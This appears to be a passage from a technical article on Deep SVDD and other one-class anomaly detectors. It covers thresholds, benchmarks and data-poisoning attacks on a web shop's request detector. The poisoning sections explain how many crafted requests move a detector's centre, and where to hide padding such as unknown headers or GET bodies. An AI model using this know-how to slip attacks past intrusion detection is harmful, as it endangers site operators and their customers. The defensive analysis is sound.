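Hojjati and Armanfard (2021), in *DASVDD*, keep the whole autoencoder. A decoder reconstructs each sample from its embedding, and both the training loss and the anomaly score are

‖x̂ − x‖² + γ ‖φ(x) − c‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and γ balances the two terms. If every sample has the same embedding, the decoder can produce only one reconstruction. The best it can do is the average training sample, and the error then equals the total variance of the data. Collapse is no longer free, so the network can have biases and the centre can move. Each training step uses 90% of a batch to update the network and the rest to update c.

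A very large γ makes the reconstruction term negligible, which brings back the problem of collapse. In a test on one CIFAR-10 class, γ = 1,000 lowered the AUC considerably. The paper sets γ to the average ratio of reconstruction error to squared distance in the untrained network, which gave values from 0.28 to 714 across datasets.

The reconstruction term keeps information in the embedding, but it does not constrain the embedding's scale. If the encoder shrinks all embeddings tenfold around the centre and the decoder enlarges them again, the reconstructions stay the same while the squared distances fall a hundredfold. The distance then contributes little to the score. The paper's training curves are consistent with this, since reconstruction error makes up nearly all of the loss after the first few iterations.

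The distance term still seems to help. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, an autoencoder with the same architecture reached a mean AUC of 80.9%, and DASVDD reached 92.6%. Deep SVDD reached 84.8%, but that comparison is less controlled because its network may have differed in other ways. DASVDD has to run the decoder on every new request, which adds computation.

### Training with labelled anomalies

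IMD-AD, which Yang and colleagues published in March 2026, uses two spheres around the same centre. Normal samples should lie inside the smaller sphere and labelled anomalies outside the larger one, and the training objective favours a wider gap. If we ignore weight decay and keep the penalty weights within the paper's limits, a constant network's objective cannot fall below zero. A network that maps normal samples to the centre and labelled anomalies some distance away has a negative objective, so collapse is never the best solution if the network can separate the labelled anomalies at all. The method learns the centre as part of the last layer and constrains the centre's length to 1, so it cannot drift to zero.

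Yang and colleagues describe the labelled anomalies as few, but they train on a random 10% of all abnormal data. For CIFAR-10 that is about 4,500 anomalies alongside 5,000 normal images, and the training anomalies come from the same nine classes as the test anomalies. The shop is unlikely to have anything comparable for attacks it has not yet seen.

| Change to Deep SVDD | AUC before | AUC after | Other differences |
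|---|---|---|---|
| Noise regulariser | 67.9% | 68.6% | biases allowed |
| Variance regulariser | 67.9% | 67.6% | biases allowed |
| DASVDD | 64.8% | 66.5% | different network |
| IMD-AD | 64.8% | 83.4% | about 4,500 labelled anomalies |

These are mean AUCs on CIFAR-10, with each class in turn as the normal one. Labels probably account for most of IMD-AD's lead. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse* also trained a version of Deep SVDD that uses labels, with about 500 anomalies from a single class. Its mean AUC was 80.9%, 13 points above the version without labels and with no special protection against collapse. In Yang and colleagues' ablation on CIFAR-10, labels alone also brought a clear improvement, and adding the margin and learning the centre and radius brought further gains.

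### Uniformly scaling flows

The invertible networks that Abu Zaid and colleagues study rule out collapse by construction, because two different inputs can never have the same embedding. They can contain biases without risk. The volume term in their training loss, which penalises shrinking, also sets the scale of the embeddings. Let m be the mean squared distance from the centre and p the number of dimensions. Multiplying all distances by s changes the loss, apart from a constant, to

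s²m − p ln s.

The minimum is at s² = p/(2m), where the mean squared distance is p/2. In a well-fitted flow, the mean squared distance of the training data should therefore be close to half the number of dimensions, which gives the builder a target that Deep SVDD lacks.

The score is also easier to interpret. Because the network scales volumes by the same factor everywhere, the squared distance equals the negative log-likelihood plus a constant. A threshold on distance is therefore a threshold on the input's likelihood under the model, which is not true of Deep SVDD in general.

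An invertible network cannot compress its input, so a CIFAR-10 image needs an embedding with 3,072 dimensions, compared with the 128 that Ruff and colleagues used. The volume factor can also explode, which is the opposite of collapse. If the training data do not vary in some direction, the network can stretch that direction indefinitely without moving any training sample, and the loss keeps falling. The four character shares create this situation because they add up to 1, so the shop should drop one of them here too. Abu Zaid and colleagues restrain the volume factor with a prior, a term in the loss that penalises extreme values.

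In the reported tests, replacing the flows inside three existing detectors for industrial images with uniformly scaling ones consistently improved detection and made training more stable. Those detectors already used flows, so the tests do not measure how much replacing Deep SVDD with a uniformly scaling flow would help.

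## Training, setting the threshold and checking accuracy

After choosing a network, a builder can follow the procedure that Ruff and colleagues used for their image experiments in 2018. An autoencoder supplies the starting weights, those weights determine the centre, and Deep SVDD training then pulls the embeddings towards the centre. The shop also needs a threshold. The 2018 paper doesn't set one because it reports only AUC, which doesn't require a threshold.

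### The training run

The shop should first split its requests into training and held-out sets, then compute any rescaling from the training set alone. Splitting by date is safer than splitting at random, because a random split puts near-identical requests from one customer's visit in both sets. In *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) found a similar leak in the official code of ADBench, a widely used collection of test datasets. For the twelve tables with fewer than 1,000 samples, the code duplicates samples before splitting them, so most test samples have a copy in the training set.

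The builder next pretrains the Deep SVDD network as an encoder, adding a decoder that mirrors it and training the pair to minimise the squared reconstruction error. Ruff and colleagues did this for 250 epochs and then for another 100, after which they discarded the decoder and kept the encoder's weights. The encoder has to follow the rules against collapse from the start, because Deep SVDD training starts from those same weights.

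The builder then fixes the centre c at the mean of the training embeddings, computed with the pretrained encoder. If the builder computes c before loading the pretrained weights, it is based on a different network's embeddings and may lie far from all those the pretrained encoder produces.

Deep SVDD training itself has two phases. Ruff and colleagues first trained for 150 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, which they call searching, then for 100 epochs at 0.00001, which they call fine-tuning. The example command in their code repository specifies only the first phase, so anyone reproducing the paper should check that the second also runs.

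These epoch counts suit small datasets. With 5,000 to 6,000 images in batches of 200, 250 epochs take 6,250 to 7,500 training steps. A million requests in batches of 200 take 5,000 steps per epoch, so the shop would reach the same number of steps in less than two epochs. It should decide in advance how long to train, because the loss is a poor guide to how well the model detects anomalies, and picking the epoch with the best test AUC makes the detector look better than it is.

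### Setting the threshold

After training, the builder scores the held-out normal samples and sets τ at a high quantile of those scores. Training scores are unsuitable because the network was optimised to make them small, so a threshold based on them will usually be too low for new customers and cause extra false alarms. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* uses a secondary dataset to compute the threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate.

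Suppose the shop holds out 1,000 requests and wants a false-positive rate of 1%. It sets τ to the tenth-highest score, 0.048. A new customer's request is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, and ten of those places are above τ. The expected false-positive rate is therefore 10/1,001, almost exactly 1%. In general, setting τ to the k-th highest of m held-out scores gives an expected rate of k/(m + 1).

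The actual false-alarm rate depends on which 1,000 requests the shop held out. For 95% of possible held-out samples, it lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. At a million requests a day, that is 4,800 to 17,000 false alarms daily.

The shop's security team can read perhaps 100 alarms a day, which requires an alarm rate of 0.01%. A held-out set of 1,000 examples is too small to set a threshold for that rate. Even with τ at the highest of the 1,000 scores, the expected alarm rate is about 0.1%, ten times too high.

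| Held-out normal requests | Expected false alarms a day with τ at the highest score | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 30 |

With 10,000 held-out requests, the shop gets the right rate on average, but the threshold depends on a single extreme request. With 100,000, the shop can use the tenth highest score and expect between 48 and 171 false alarms a day. These figures assume that the held-out requests are independent and resemble future traffic. Fifty requests from one visit carry much less information than fifty from different customers, and a site redesign can suddenly make the threshold wrong. Retraining also changes the scale of the scores, so each new network needs a new τ.

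The radius from the soft-boundary objective is a poor substitute for this procedure. *Time-domain anomalies in solar and stellar flares* (2026) uses Deep SVDD to find unusual flares. It sets ν = 0.1 and puts the radius at the matching quantile of the distances, so about 10% of the training data lies outside the sphere. That may suit astronomers who want a list of candidates to look through, but at the shop it would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day.

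A flagged request is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the detector selected it for being extreme. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) tests whether flagged samples differ significantly from a separate set of normal ones. On five real tabular datasets, including breast cancer and credit fraud data, a naive test that ignored this selection failed to control false positives. The paper's own test accounts for it.

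The shop needs examples of attacks, not just held-out customers, to estimate how many attacks the detector misses. If it has 20 recorded attacks and 16 of them score above τ, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. This range applies only to attacks like the recorded ones.

### The 2018 experiments

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained ten detectors, each with a different class as the normal one, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Each detector's training set contained only images of its normal class, about 6,000 for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Each test set held 10,000 images from all ten classes, so roughly nine in ten were anomalies.

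The competing methods included kernel SVDD and an autoencoder scored by its reconstruction error. Isolation forest splits the data at random and gives high scores to samples that few splits are enough to isolate. Kernel density estimation measures how densely the training samples lie around a new one. AnoGAN trains an image generator on normal data and scores an image by how badly the generator can imitate it. Averaging the paper's AUCs over the ten classes gives:

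| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, one-class objective | 94.8% | 64.8% |
| Deep SVDD, soft-boundary objective | 93.5% | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 92.3% | 55.5% |
| Kernel SVDD | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| AnoGAN | 91.3% | 61.8% |
| Autoencoder | 89.7% | 59.4% |
| Kernel density estimation | 86.9% | 64.9% |

Deep SVDD had a clear lead on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was level with kernel SVDD, but kernel SVDD had an advantage because Ruff and colleagues tuned its kernel width on a random 10% of the test samples. Kernel density estimation also matched Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10, and it had no such advantage because they chose its bandwidth by cross-validation on the training data.

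The CIFAR-10 results also vary widely around the average, depending on which class is treated as normal. Deep SVDD reached 75.9% with ships as the normal class but only 50.8%, close to chance, with birds. Kernel SVDD and kernel density estimation beat all the deep methods on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues point out that these classes have a strong global structure. For example, most truck pictures divide horizontally into street and sky. A network built from small local filters may be a poor choice for that kind of regularity.

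The one-class objective did slightly better than the soft-boundary objective on both datasets, even though the soft-boundary figures come from the better of two settings of ν. Ruff and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no anomalies, so leaving some samples outside the sphere had no benefit. The experiment therefore cannot show which objective works better on contaminated training data.

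In a third test, closer to a security problem, Ruff and colleagues trained on 780 pictures of stop signs and tried to detect signs that an attack algorithm had altered to fool an image classifier. The one-class objective reached an AUC of 80.3%, against 79.1% for the autoencoder and 67.5% for kernel SVDD. The test set had 270 normal signs and only 20 altered ones. With so few anomalies, the sampling error of the AUC is about 6 points by a standard approximation, so the lead over the autoencoder could easily be chance. The highest-scoring signs also included unaltered ones that were badly cropped or photographed from odd angles.

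Later papers often repeat the 2018 numbers, so agreement between them is not always replication. Yang and colleagues' Deep SVDD results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 match the original table class by class. The 2018 paper did not use Fashion-MNIST, and later papers report different Deep SVDD averages for it. Yang and colleagues give 90.3%, while Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023), in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, give 84.8%. This 5.5-point difference between implementations is larger than many of the improvements papers claim over Deep SVDD.

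### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most of the best image detectors now start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection of images, rather than learning their features from the normal data alone. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a common design. A frozen network, DINOv2, divides each normal image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, which the detector stores. The detector then compares each patch of a new image with the most similar stored patch, and a large distance marks a possible defect. The method needs no training on the normal images, and it shows where in the image the possible defect is.

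*How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on MVTec AD and VisA, two collections of industrial photographs with 27 categories in total. AnomalyDINO, which uses the patch comparison just described, reached mean AUCs of 99.2% on MVTec AD and 97.2% on VisA. SubspaceAD, which measures how far a patch departs from the main directions of variation among normal patches, reached 99.2% and 98.2%. A variational autoencoder trained only on the normal images reached 69.1% and 78.0%.

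Progress on CIFAR-10 has been just as large, although the tests differ slightly from those used in 2018. In *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, Park, Seo and Kim (2025) train two networks to imitate DINOv2 on normal images, then score a new image by how poorly the networks imitate DINOv2 on it. They report 97.8% on CIFAR-10 when one model has to cover several normal classes.

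Some of this gain comes from the pretrained network having already been trained on images like the anomalies. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) fits an SVDD boundary to pretrained features with the help of labelled anomalies. It normally uses a network trained on the labelled categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but for a test on those same categories it switches to a network trained without labels, to avoid leaking information. CIFAR-10 raises the same concern to a lesser degree, because ImageNet also contains dogs, frogs and trucks, and a network trained on labelled trucks makes it easier to tell a truck from a frog. The shop cannot count on its pretrained network having been trained on examples of the next attack.

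Results on tabular data are more relevant to web requests, and Deep SVDD does poorly on this kind of data. Yi and colleagues tested it on the 47 classical tabular datasets in ADBench, as did Bershtman and Cohen. Both groups used clean training data and five random seeds. Yi and colleagues trained on 50% of the normal samples and Bershtman and Cohen on 70%, but their mean AUCs for Deep SVDD were almost identical.

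| Method | Yi and colleagues | Bershtman and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Best method in the study | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Nearest neighbours on raw features | not tested | 85.1% |
| Isolation forest | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| One-class SVM | 79.6% | 75.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Deep SVDD had the lowest mean AUC of the 15 methods in the first study and came 13th of 18 in the second. It was also the least stable method in the first study, where the standard deviation of its AUC across seeds averaged 4.8 points per table, compared with 1.6 for isolation forest. Without labelled anomalies, a builder cannot tell whether a particular seed has produced a poor detector. The builder can train several networks, rank a request's score among each network's held-out scores and average the ranks, which should reduce the risk of relying on a poor network.

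Neither study tuned Deep SVDD for individual tables, so tuning it may give better results than these averages. Xiao and colleagues list higher F1 scores for Deep SVDD than for a one-class SVM on all five of their tables. F1 combines precision and the share of anomalies detected. But Yang and colleagues, who tuned ν, still got mean AUCs of only 67.0%, 83.9% and 64.5% for Deep SVDD on three small tables, compared with 85.6%, 89.2% and 92.0% for isolation forest. The shop should therefore run isolation forest and nearest neighbours on its own data first, and adopt Deep SVDD only if it detects known attacks better at the same false-positive rate.

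The best method in Yi and colleagues' study beat Deep SVDD by 11.6 points without training its network, which suggests that training may be Deep SVDD's weak point. The method passes each sample through one layer of random weights, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which accounts for how much normal samples vary in each direction.

Bershtman and Cohen's results are more favourable to the Deep SVDD objective. They start from TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, and score each sample by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the network's embeddings. This gave a mean AUC of 85.2%. Fine-tuning the network for two epochs to pull the normal embeddings towards a fixed centre raised the mean to 85.9% and improved results on 31 of the 47 tables. Pulling embeddings towards a point can therefore help when the features are already good. However, the final score still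 uses the distance to the nearest neighbours, not the distance to the centre. All these comparisons use clean training data, and contamination changes the ranking.

### What distance from the centre misses

A network can discard the information that makes an input anomalous, as it did with feature B in the earlier two-feature example, and no scoring rule applied to the embeddings can recover it. The shop can look for features the network ignores by changing one feature at a time in a normal request and checking whether the score changes. If the number of quotation marks can rise from 2 to 200 without changing the score, the detector needs a separate rule for quotation marks.

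In other cases, an attack is distinguishable from normal customers in the embedding, but not by its distance from the centre. Suppose customers' embeddings have two dimensions and vary around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An attack at (0, 1) relative to the centre is ten standard deviations out in the second dimension, but its squared distance is 1, about the same as the customer average of 1.01. Mahalanobis distance scales each dimension by its spread and accounts for correlations between dimensions. The attack's squared distance is then 100, against an average of 2 for customers. Mahalanobis distance requires only the covariance matrix of the training embeddings, so it is easy to try on a trained Deep SVDD network.

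Xiao and colleagues identify another problem, that much of the sphere can be empty. The Deep SVDD objective brings embeddings close to c on average, but nothing in it makes them fill the space around c. When Xiao and colleagues trained Deep SVDD to map a table of thyroid patients to two dimensions, the sphere that enclosed the normal patients also enclosed a large empty region. A smaller radius would have excluded many normal patients and still kept much of the gap. The detector classifies any anomaly that the network maps into such a region as normal.

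When embeddings have many dimensions, the region around the centre can be almost empty. Suppose the embeddings have 32 dimensions and follow a Gaussian distribution around c with variance 1 in each dimension. The squared distances then average 32 with a standard deviation of 8, and fewer than one customer in 25,000 lies within half the typical distance of c. An attack that lands exactly on c scores zero, which ranks it as more normal than every customer, although customers almost never appear there. Real embeddings usually vary strongly in fewer dimensions, which makes the effect smaller.

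The shop can check for an empty centre with the held-out scores it already has. If all 100,000 held-out requests score above 0.004, a request that scores 0.0001 is suspicious. A second threshold at the low end would catch it but would also raise some false alarms. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 0.01%, the shop could flag requests that score above the fifth highest held-out score or below the fifth lowest.

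Xiao and colleagues instead train the network to match its embeddings to a simple target distribution, such as points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. They also train a decoder to reconstruct the input from the embeddings, so that the embeddings keep enough information about it. With the spherical surface, a sample can be scored by the absolute difference between its distance from the origin and the radius, so a sample near the centre counts as anomalous. This version reached a mean AUC of 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 94.7% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 64.8% and 84.8% for Deep SVDD. Part of the lead may come from tuning, because they chose the weight of the reconstruction term and the number of neighbours separately for each class. A builder without labelled anomalies has little basis for choosing these values.

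Those results use another score proposed by Xiao and colleagues, the average distance from a sample's embedding to its k nearest training embeddings. This score does not depend on the normal region having a particular shape, so it can detect an anomaly in a gap anywhere among the training embeddings. It beat the simple distance rules on most classes and tables, but Xiao and colleagues compared them on their own networks, not on Deep SVDD.

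A builder can add this score to an existing Deep SVDD detector without retraining, but must then set a new threshold from held-out data. The detector also has to keep its training embeddings, which Deep SVDD alone doesn't require. For a million requests with 32-dimensional embeddings, the shop would have to store about 128 megabytes and search them for every new request. Most web servers can handle that, but a small sensor might not.

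## Calculating how far added data can move a centre

Almost all the accuracy figures so far come from detectors trained on clean data. An attacker with append access can add to that data, and a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate the effect on the centroid detector. Kloft and Laskov published this analysis as a preprint in 2010 and expanded it for a journal in 2012.

They study a centroid detector that starts with a centre c₀, computed from n normal samples, and a fixed radius r. It updates the centre after every sample it accepts, and rejected samples never enter the training data. The shop's weekly retraining on accepted requests works much the same way.

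To make the detector accept a particular attack A outside the sphere, the attacker sends a series of harmless samples that each drag the centre slightly towards A, until the sphere covers it. The relative displacement measures progress in radii:

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r,

where cᵢ is the centre after i added samples and a is the vector of length 1 that points from c₀ towards A. An attack that starts 1.18 radii from the centre is 0.18 radii outside the sphere, so the attacker needs D = 0.18.

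### Where an added sample has the most effect

Suppose each new sample x has weight 1/n in the updated centre, so that

c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

The step raises D by (x − c) · a / (nr). The dot product is the distance from c to x, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the direction of the target. The distance can't exceed r, because the detector rejects anything farther out, and the cosine is largest when x lies straight towards the target. The best choice is therefore

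x = c + r a,

the point on the boundary nearest the target, and it raises D by 1/n. A sample on the boundary but 60 degrees off course gains half as much, as does one that points the right way but lies only halfway to the boundary.

The best position for an added sample moves with the centre, so later samples can lie outside the original sphere, where the original detector would have rejected them.

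### How the choice of window changes the cost

If the detector keeps all its data, each new sample counts for less than the one before. The first has weight 1/(n + 1), the second 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i samples in the best positions,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. Solving for i gives

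i ≥ n(e^D − 1),

so the number of samples grows exponentially with the displacement. Nelson and Joseph first reached this reassuring result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give another proof.

The protection has a price, because old data holds back legitimate changes as well. If the shop keeps a year of logs and then redesigns its site, data from the new site makes up less than 2% of the total a week later. Most detectors therefore use a window of fixed size n and drop one old sample for each new one. Kloft and Laskov consider four rules for choosing what to drop:

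- **Average-out** subtracts the current centre in place of an actual sample, so the detector doesn't need to store its data.
- **Random-out** drops a sample at random.
- **Oldest-out** drops the oldest sample.
- **Nearest-out** drops the sample closest to the new one.

Under average-out, each well-placed sample raises D by 1/n, so D = i/n after i such samples. Random-out gives the same result on average, because the expected position of a randomly chosen sample is the centre.

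Oldest-out is weaker, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as similar, because it first removes the original normal samples, which were holding the centre back. Each step then raises D by about (D + 1)/n, so D = (1 + 1/n)^i − 1 on average until the original samples run out. This rule applies to the shop, which trains on its most recent requests. The table gives the approximate number of samples for n = 1,000 if all new data comes from the attacker.

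| Displacement D | All data kept | Average-out or random-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 694 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 1,160 |

Keeping all data makes a large difference at D = 2 but hardly any at D = 0.18, so the exponential result offers little protection when attacks lie just outside the boundary.

Kloft and Laskov found that an attacker can also move the centre under nearest-out, even though replacing a sample with a close neighbour should barely move it. The attacker picks one training sample and places a new one as far towards the target as possible while that training sample remains its nearest neighbour. In simulations with 100 Gaussian samples, the displacement still grew in proportion to i. The centre moved slowly in 2 dimensions, but in 100 dimensions it moved slightly faster than under average-out.

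They explain this with a rough volume argument. In d dimensions, n balls of radius n^(−1/d) have the same total volume as one ball of radius 1. With n = 100, that radius is 0.1 in 2 dimensions and 0.95 in 100 dimensions, so in high dimensions even the nearest training sample is far away. Web traffic has enough dimensions for this to matter. In their data, retaining 99% of the variance in 1,000 requests took about 250 dimensions.

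### The ceiling when the attacker supplies only a share

An attacker rarely supplies all the new data. Suppose a share ε of arriving samples comes from the attacker and the rest are normal samples whose mean stays at c₀. Under average-out, each attack sample raises D by 1/n. A normal sample is on average D radii behind the current centre, so it lowers D by D/n. The expected change per arriving sample is

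(ε − (1 − ε)D)/n,

which is positive while D is small and reaches zero at

D = ε/(1 − ε).

On average the centre gets no farther than this, however long the attack lasts. The full formula for the expected displacement is

E(Dᵢ) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ε)/n)^i] · ε/(1 − ε),

where i now counts all arriving samples, including the normal ones. At ε = 5%, the ceiling is 0.053 radii. The centre covers 61% of that distance after n arrivals and 99% after 5n. Kloft and Laskov simulated this case with n = 100,000, and the average of ten runs closely followed the formula.

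The ceiling ε/(1 − ε) is the number of attack samples per normal sample, so moving the centre by 0.18 radii takes 18 attack requests for every 100 customer requests. Moving it by 2 radii takes 200 for every 100, or two thirds of all traffic. An attacker who sends 10,000 requests a day alongside the shop's million customer requests can move the centre by only about 0.01 radii.

Turning the formula around gives the critical share, the smallest poison share that can produce a displacement D:

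ε = D/(1 + D).

The window size doesn't appear in this formula, so using a larger window or keeping all data delays the attack but doesn't change the limit on how far it can move the centre.

The same ceiling applies if the shop replaces its whole training set every week. All attack requests in a given week lie one radius from the same centre, and retraining changes the displacement from D to ε(D + 1). At ε = 15%, D is 0.150 after the first retraining, 0.173 after the second and 0.176 after the third, which is almost the ceiling. The attacker achieves 85% of the possible displacement in the first week, so the shop can't rely on noticing a long, gradual drift.

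These are averages, and single runs vary around them. For n = 1,000 and ε = 5%, Kloft and Laskov's variance bound allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, almost half the ceiling. For n = 100,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.0024 radii. With a small window, a patient attacker slightly below the critical share may therefore succeed by chance.

### Adding a limit on false positives

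The calculation so far assumes that every normal sample enters the training data, even after the sphere has moved away from it. A real detector would reject some of them, starting with those on the side away from the target. Those samples pull the centre back the most, so rejecting them helps the attacker.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule: if the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to its original centre and the attack has failed. While the rate stays below α, rejections weaken the pull of normal samples by a fraction α at most. They can also shift the average of the remaining normal samples towards the target, by at most α radii. The new balance gives

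D ≤ (ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α)).

When α = 0, this equals the earlier ceiling. At ε = 5%, a false-alarm limit of 0.5% raises the ceiling only from 0.053 to 0.058, but a limit of 10% raises it to 0.170. A company that tolerates many false alarms could therefore let an attacker move the centre much further.

The critical share becomes

ε = 1 − 1/((1 − α)(1 + D)).

Kloft and Laskov use the simpler D/(1 + D) because α is usually small. The longer formula gives a lower figure, which is safer for a defender who wants a guarantee. The proof also requires the normal data to be symmetric around c₀ along the direction of the attack, and real traffic may not be.

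### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew 2,950 at random as normal data. The attacks were 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems. They represented each request as a vector recording how often each three-byte sequence occurred, and rescaled the vector to length 1. With clean training data, the detector reached 98.7% of the maximum possible area under the ROC curve over false-positive rates below 1%.

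In the first poisoning test, the attacker supplied all new data to a nearest-out detector with a window of 250 requests. The detector accepted each of the 20 exploits once the attacker had replaced between 2% and 35% of the window (0% to 35% in the preprint), or at most 88 requests. The centre moved about half as fast as i/n.

Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower progress to the approximations that a real attack needs. An attacker can calculate the ideal vector, but there may be no request that produces it. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining normal requests together, which makes the result long and conspicuous. An attacker could put the added text where the server ignores it, such as in unknown headers or in the body of a GET request, which normally has none. Defenders can check their training data for unusually long requests, unknown headers and GET requests with bodies.

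They next trained on 1,000 normal requests, set the radius for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and measured how far each exploit lay outside the sphere. They then calculated the critical shares as D/(1 + D). The last column below lists the shares given by the longer formula for the same distances.

| Exploit | Distance outside the sphere (radii) | Critical share | Critical share with α = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
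| ALT-N WebAdmin (closest) | 0.058 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| AWStats | 0.067 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| eDirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (farthest) | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Five of the 20 exploits have critical shares below 10%, and the other 15 have shares between 13.2% and 15.2%. The journal article gives the range as 5% to 20%. The short conference version, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), gives 5% to 15%, which the table supports.

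If the exploits lay equally close to the shop's boundary, an attacker would need to add between 58,000 and 179,000 requests a day to the million from customers. That is about two requests a second at most, which a single computer can easily send. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating this much traffic would be prohibitively expensive on a busy site, but that seems unlikely for the shop, where the attacker's main difficulty would be avoiding notice.

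They also simulated attacks on an average-out detector to check the critical shares. For the WebDAV exploit, the attack failed at a poison share of 14% and succeeded at 16%, and the theory predicts 15.2%. For the ALT-N exploit, it failed at 4.5% (misprinted as 45% in the journal text) and succeeded at 6%, and the theory predicts 5.5%. Both results agree with the theory, but the tested shares are too far apart to show which of the two critical-share formulas is more accurate.

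The false-positive limit of 0.5% comes from a separate test, in which the researchers trained the detector with various shares of poisoned data and recorded the highest false-positive rate. They judged that this limit would rarely interrupt normal operation. But they measured the rate on only 500 held-out requests, so each false alarm adds 0.2 percentage points and three exceed the limit. A company would need far more held-out data to apply such a limit reliably.

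### What the formulas assume

Some of the assumptions favour the attacker, which makes the bounds safer for a defender to use. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker always knows the exact centre and can place samples anywhere within the sphere. A real attacker knows less and has to send valid requests. The bounds also apply to kernel versions of the centroid detector, where it is even harder to find an input that maps to the desired position.

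Other assumptions favour the defender, namely that the detector starts with clean data, keeps its radius fixed and filters every new sample. Without the filter, one sample 1,000 radii away would move the centre of a 1,000-sample window by one radius. Rescaling vectors to length 1 rules out such extremes, because no two can then be more than 2 units apart. If the detector recalculated its radius from new data, the attacker could manipulate that too, which is one reason Kloft and Laskov keep it fixed.

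The least realistic assumption may be that normal data stays stable. If customers' behaviour changes so that the mean of normal traffic moves m radii towards the target, the ceiling rises to m + ε/(1 − ε). Suppose a site redesign moves the mean 0.05 radii towards the ALT-N exploit. The attacker then has only 0.008 radii left to cover, and the critical share falls from 5.5% to 0.8%. The ten days of traffic in the experiments contain none of the seasonal change the shop sees, so the experiments barely test this risk.

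These formulas also require the features to stay fixed, so that added samples move the centre but don't change how the detector represents a request. They don't apply directly to Deep SVDD, because its centre is fixed and added data changes the network.

### Estimates for one-class SVMs and nearest-neighbour detectors

Bhargava and Clifton (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, estimate how many samples an attacker must add to make a one-class SVM accept an attack as normal. The attacker can't alter the attack itself, for example a large purchase with a stolen credit card, but can add fake records around it. The SVM then moves its boundary to include this denser region and the attack within it. They used linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels on data that included network intrusions, credit card fraud and thyroid disease. They report that controlling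 0.01% of the training data is enough for a targeted attack, and that the share of attacks that evade detection rises to 100%.

The 0.01% figure is far below the 5% to 15% for the centroid detector, but it is hard to interpret because Bhargava and Clifton published it on a poster that gives no training-set sizes. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (2019), a doctoral thesis from the same project, Bhargava used 700 normal records for a related experiment on network intrusions. 0.01% of 700 records is less than a tenth of one record. The intended figure may have been a fraction of 0.01, which is 1%.

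A one-class SVM can nevertheless be easier to poison than a centroid detector, because a support vector can carry more weight than a single sample has in a centroid. At ν = 0.05, poison that makes up 0.01% of the data can carry up to 0.2% of the total weight. That might be enough for the attack to succeed with a narrow Gaussian kernel, where only nearby samples affect the score. With a linear kernel, the poison would hardly move the boundary, so the attack sample would already have to lie very close to the boundary.

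Bhargava's thesis gives clearer figures for local outlier factor, a method that compares the density around a sample with the density around its nearest neighbours. With 20 neighbours, the attacker had to add 7.6 samples on average, or 1.4% of the training data. The number of samples needed depends mainly on the number of neighbours, so extra normal data offers much less protection than it does for a centroid detector.

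The same weakness affects a Deep SVDD detector that scores requests by their average distance to the k nearest training embeddings. If k stored embeddings are identical to the attack's embedding, the attack's score is zero, regardless of the training set's size. A filter that rejects samples near the attack's embedding would block this direct method.

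## Calculating how added data changes a learned network

Deep SVDD fixes its centre c before training, so poisoned data changes the network during training instead of moving the centre towards an attack, as it does in a centroid detector. If an attacker adds copies of an attack to the training data, the objective pulls their embeddings towards c like those of any other training point, and the network learns to map that attack to the centre.

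*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this kind of manipulation less than evasion for industrial control systems, and that the existing work there concentrates on detectors that keep learning after deployment. It also cites Rubinstein and colleagues, who poisoned detectors based on principal component analysis, a method that learns the main directions in which normal data vary. For Deep SVDD with a linear network, a short derivation gives the exact effect of the poison.

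### Training as regression onto a constant

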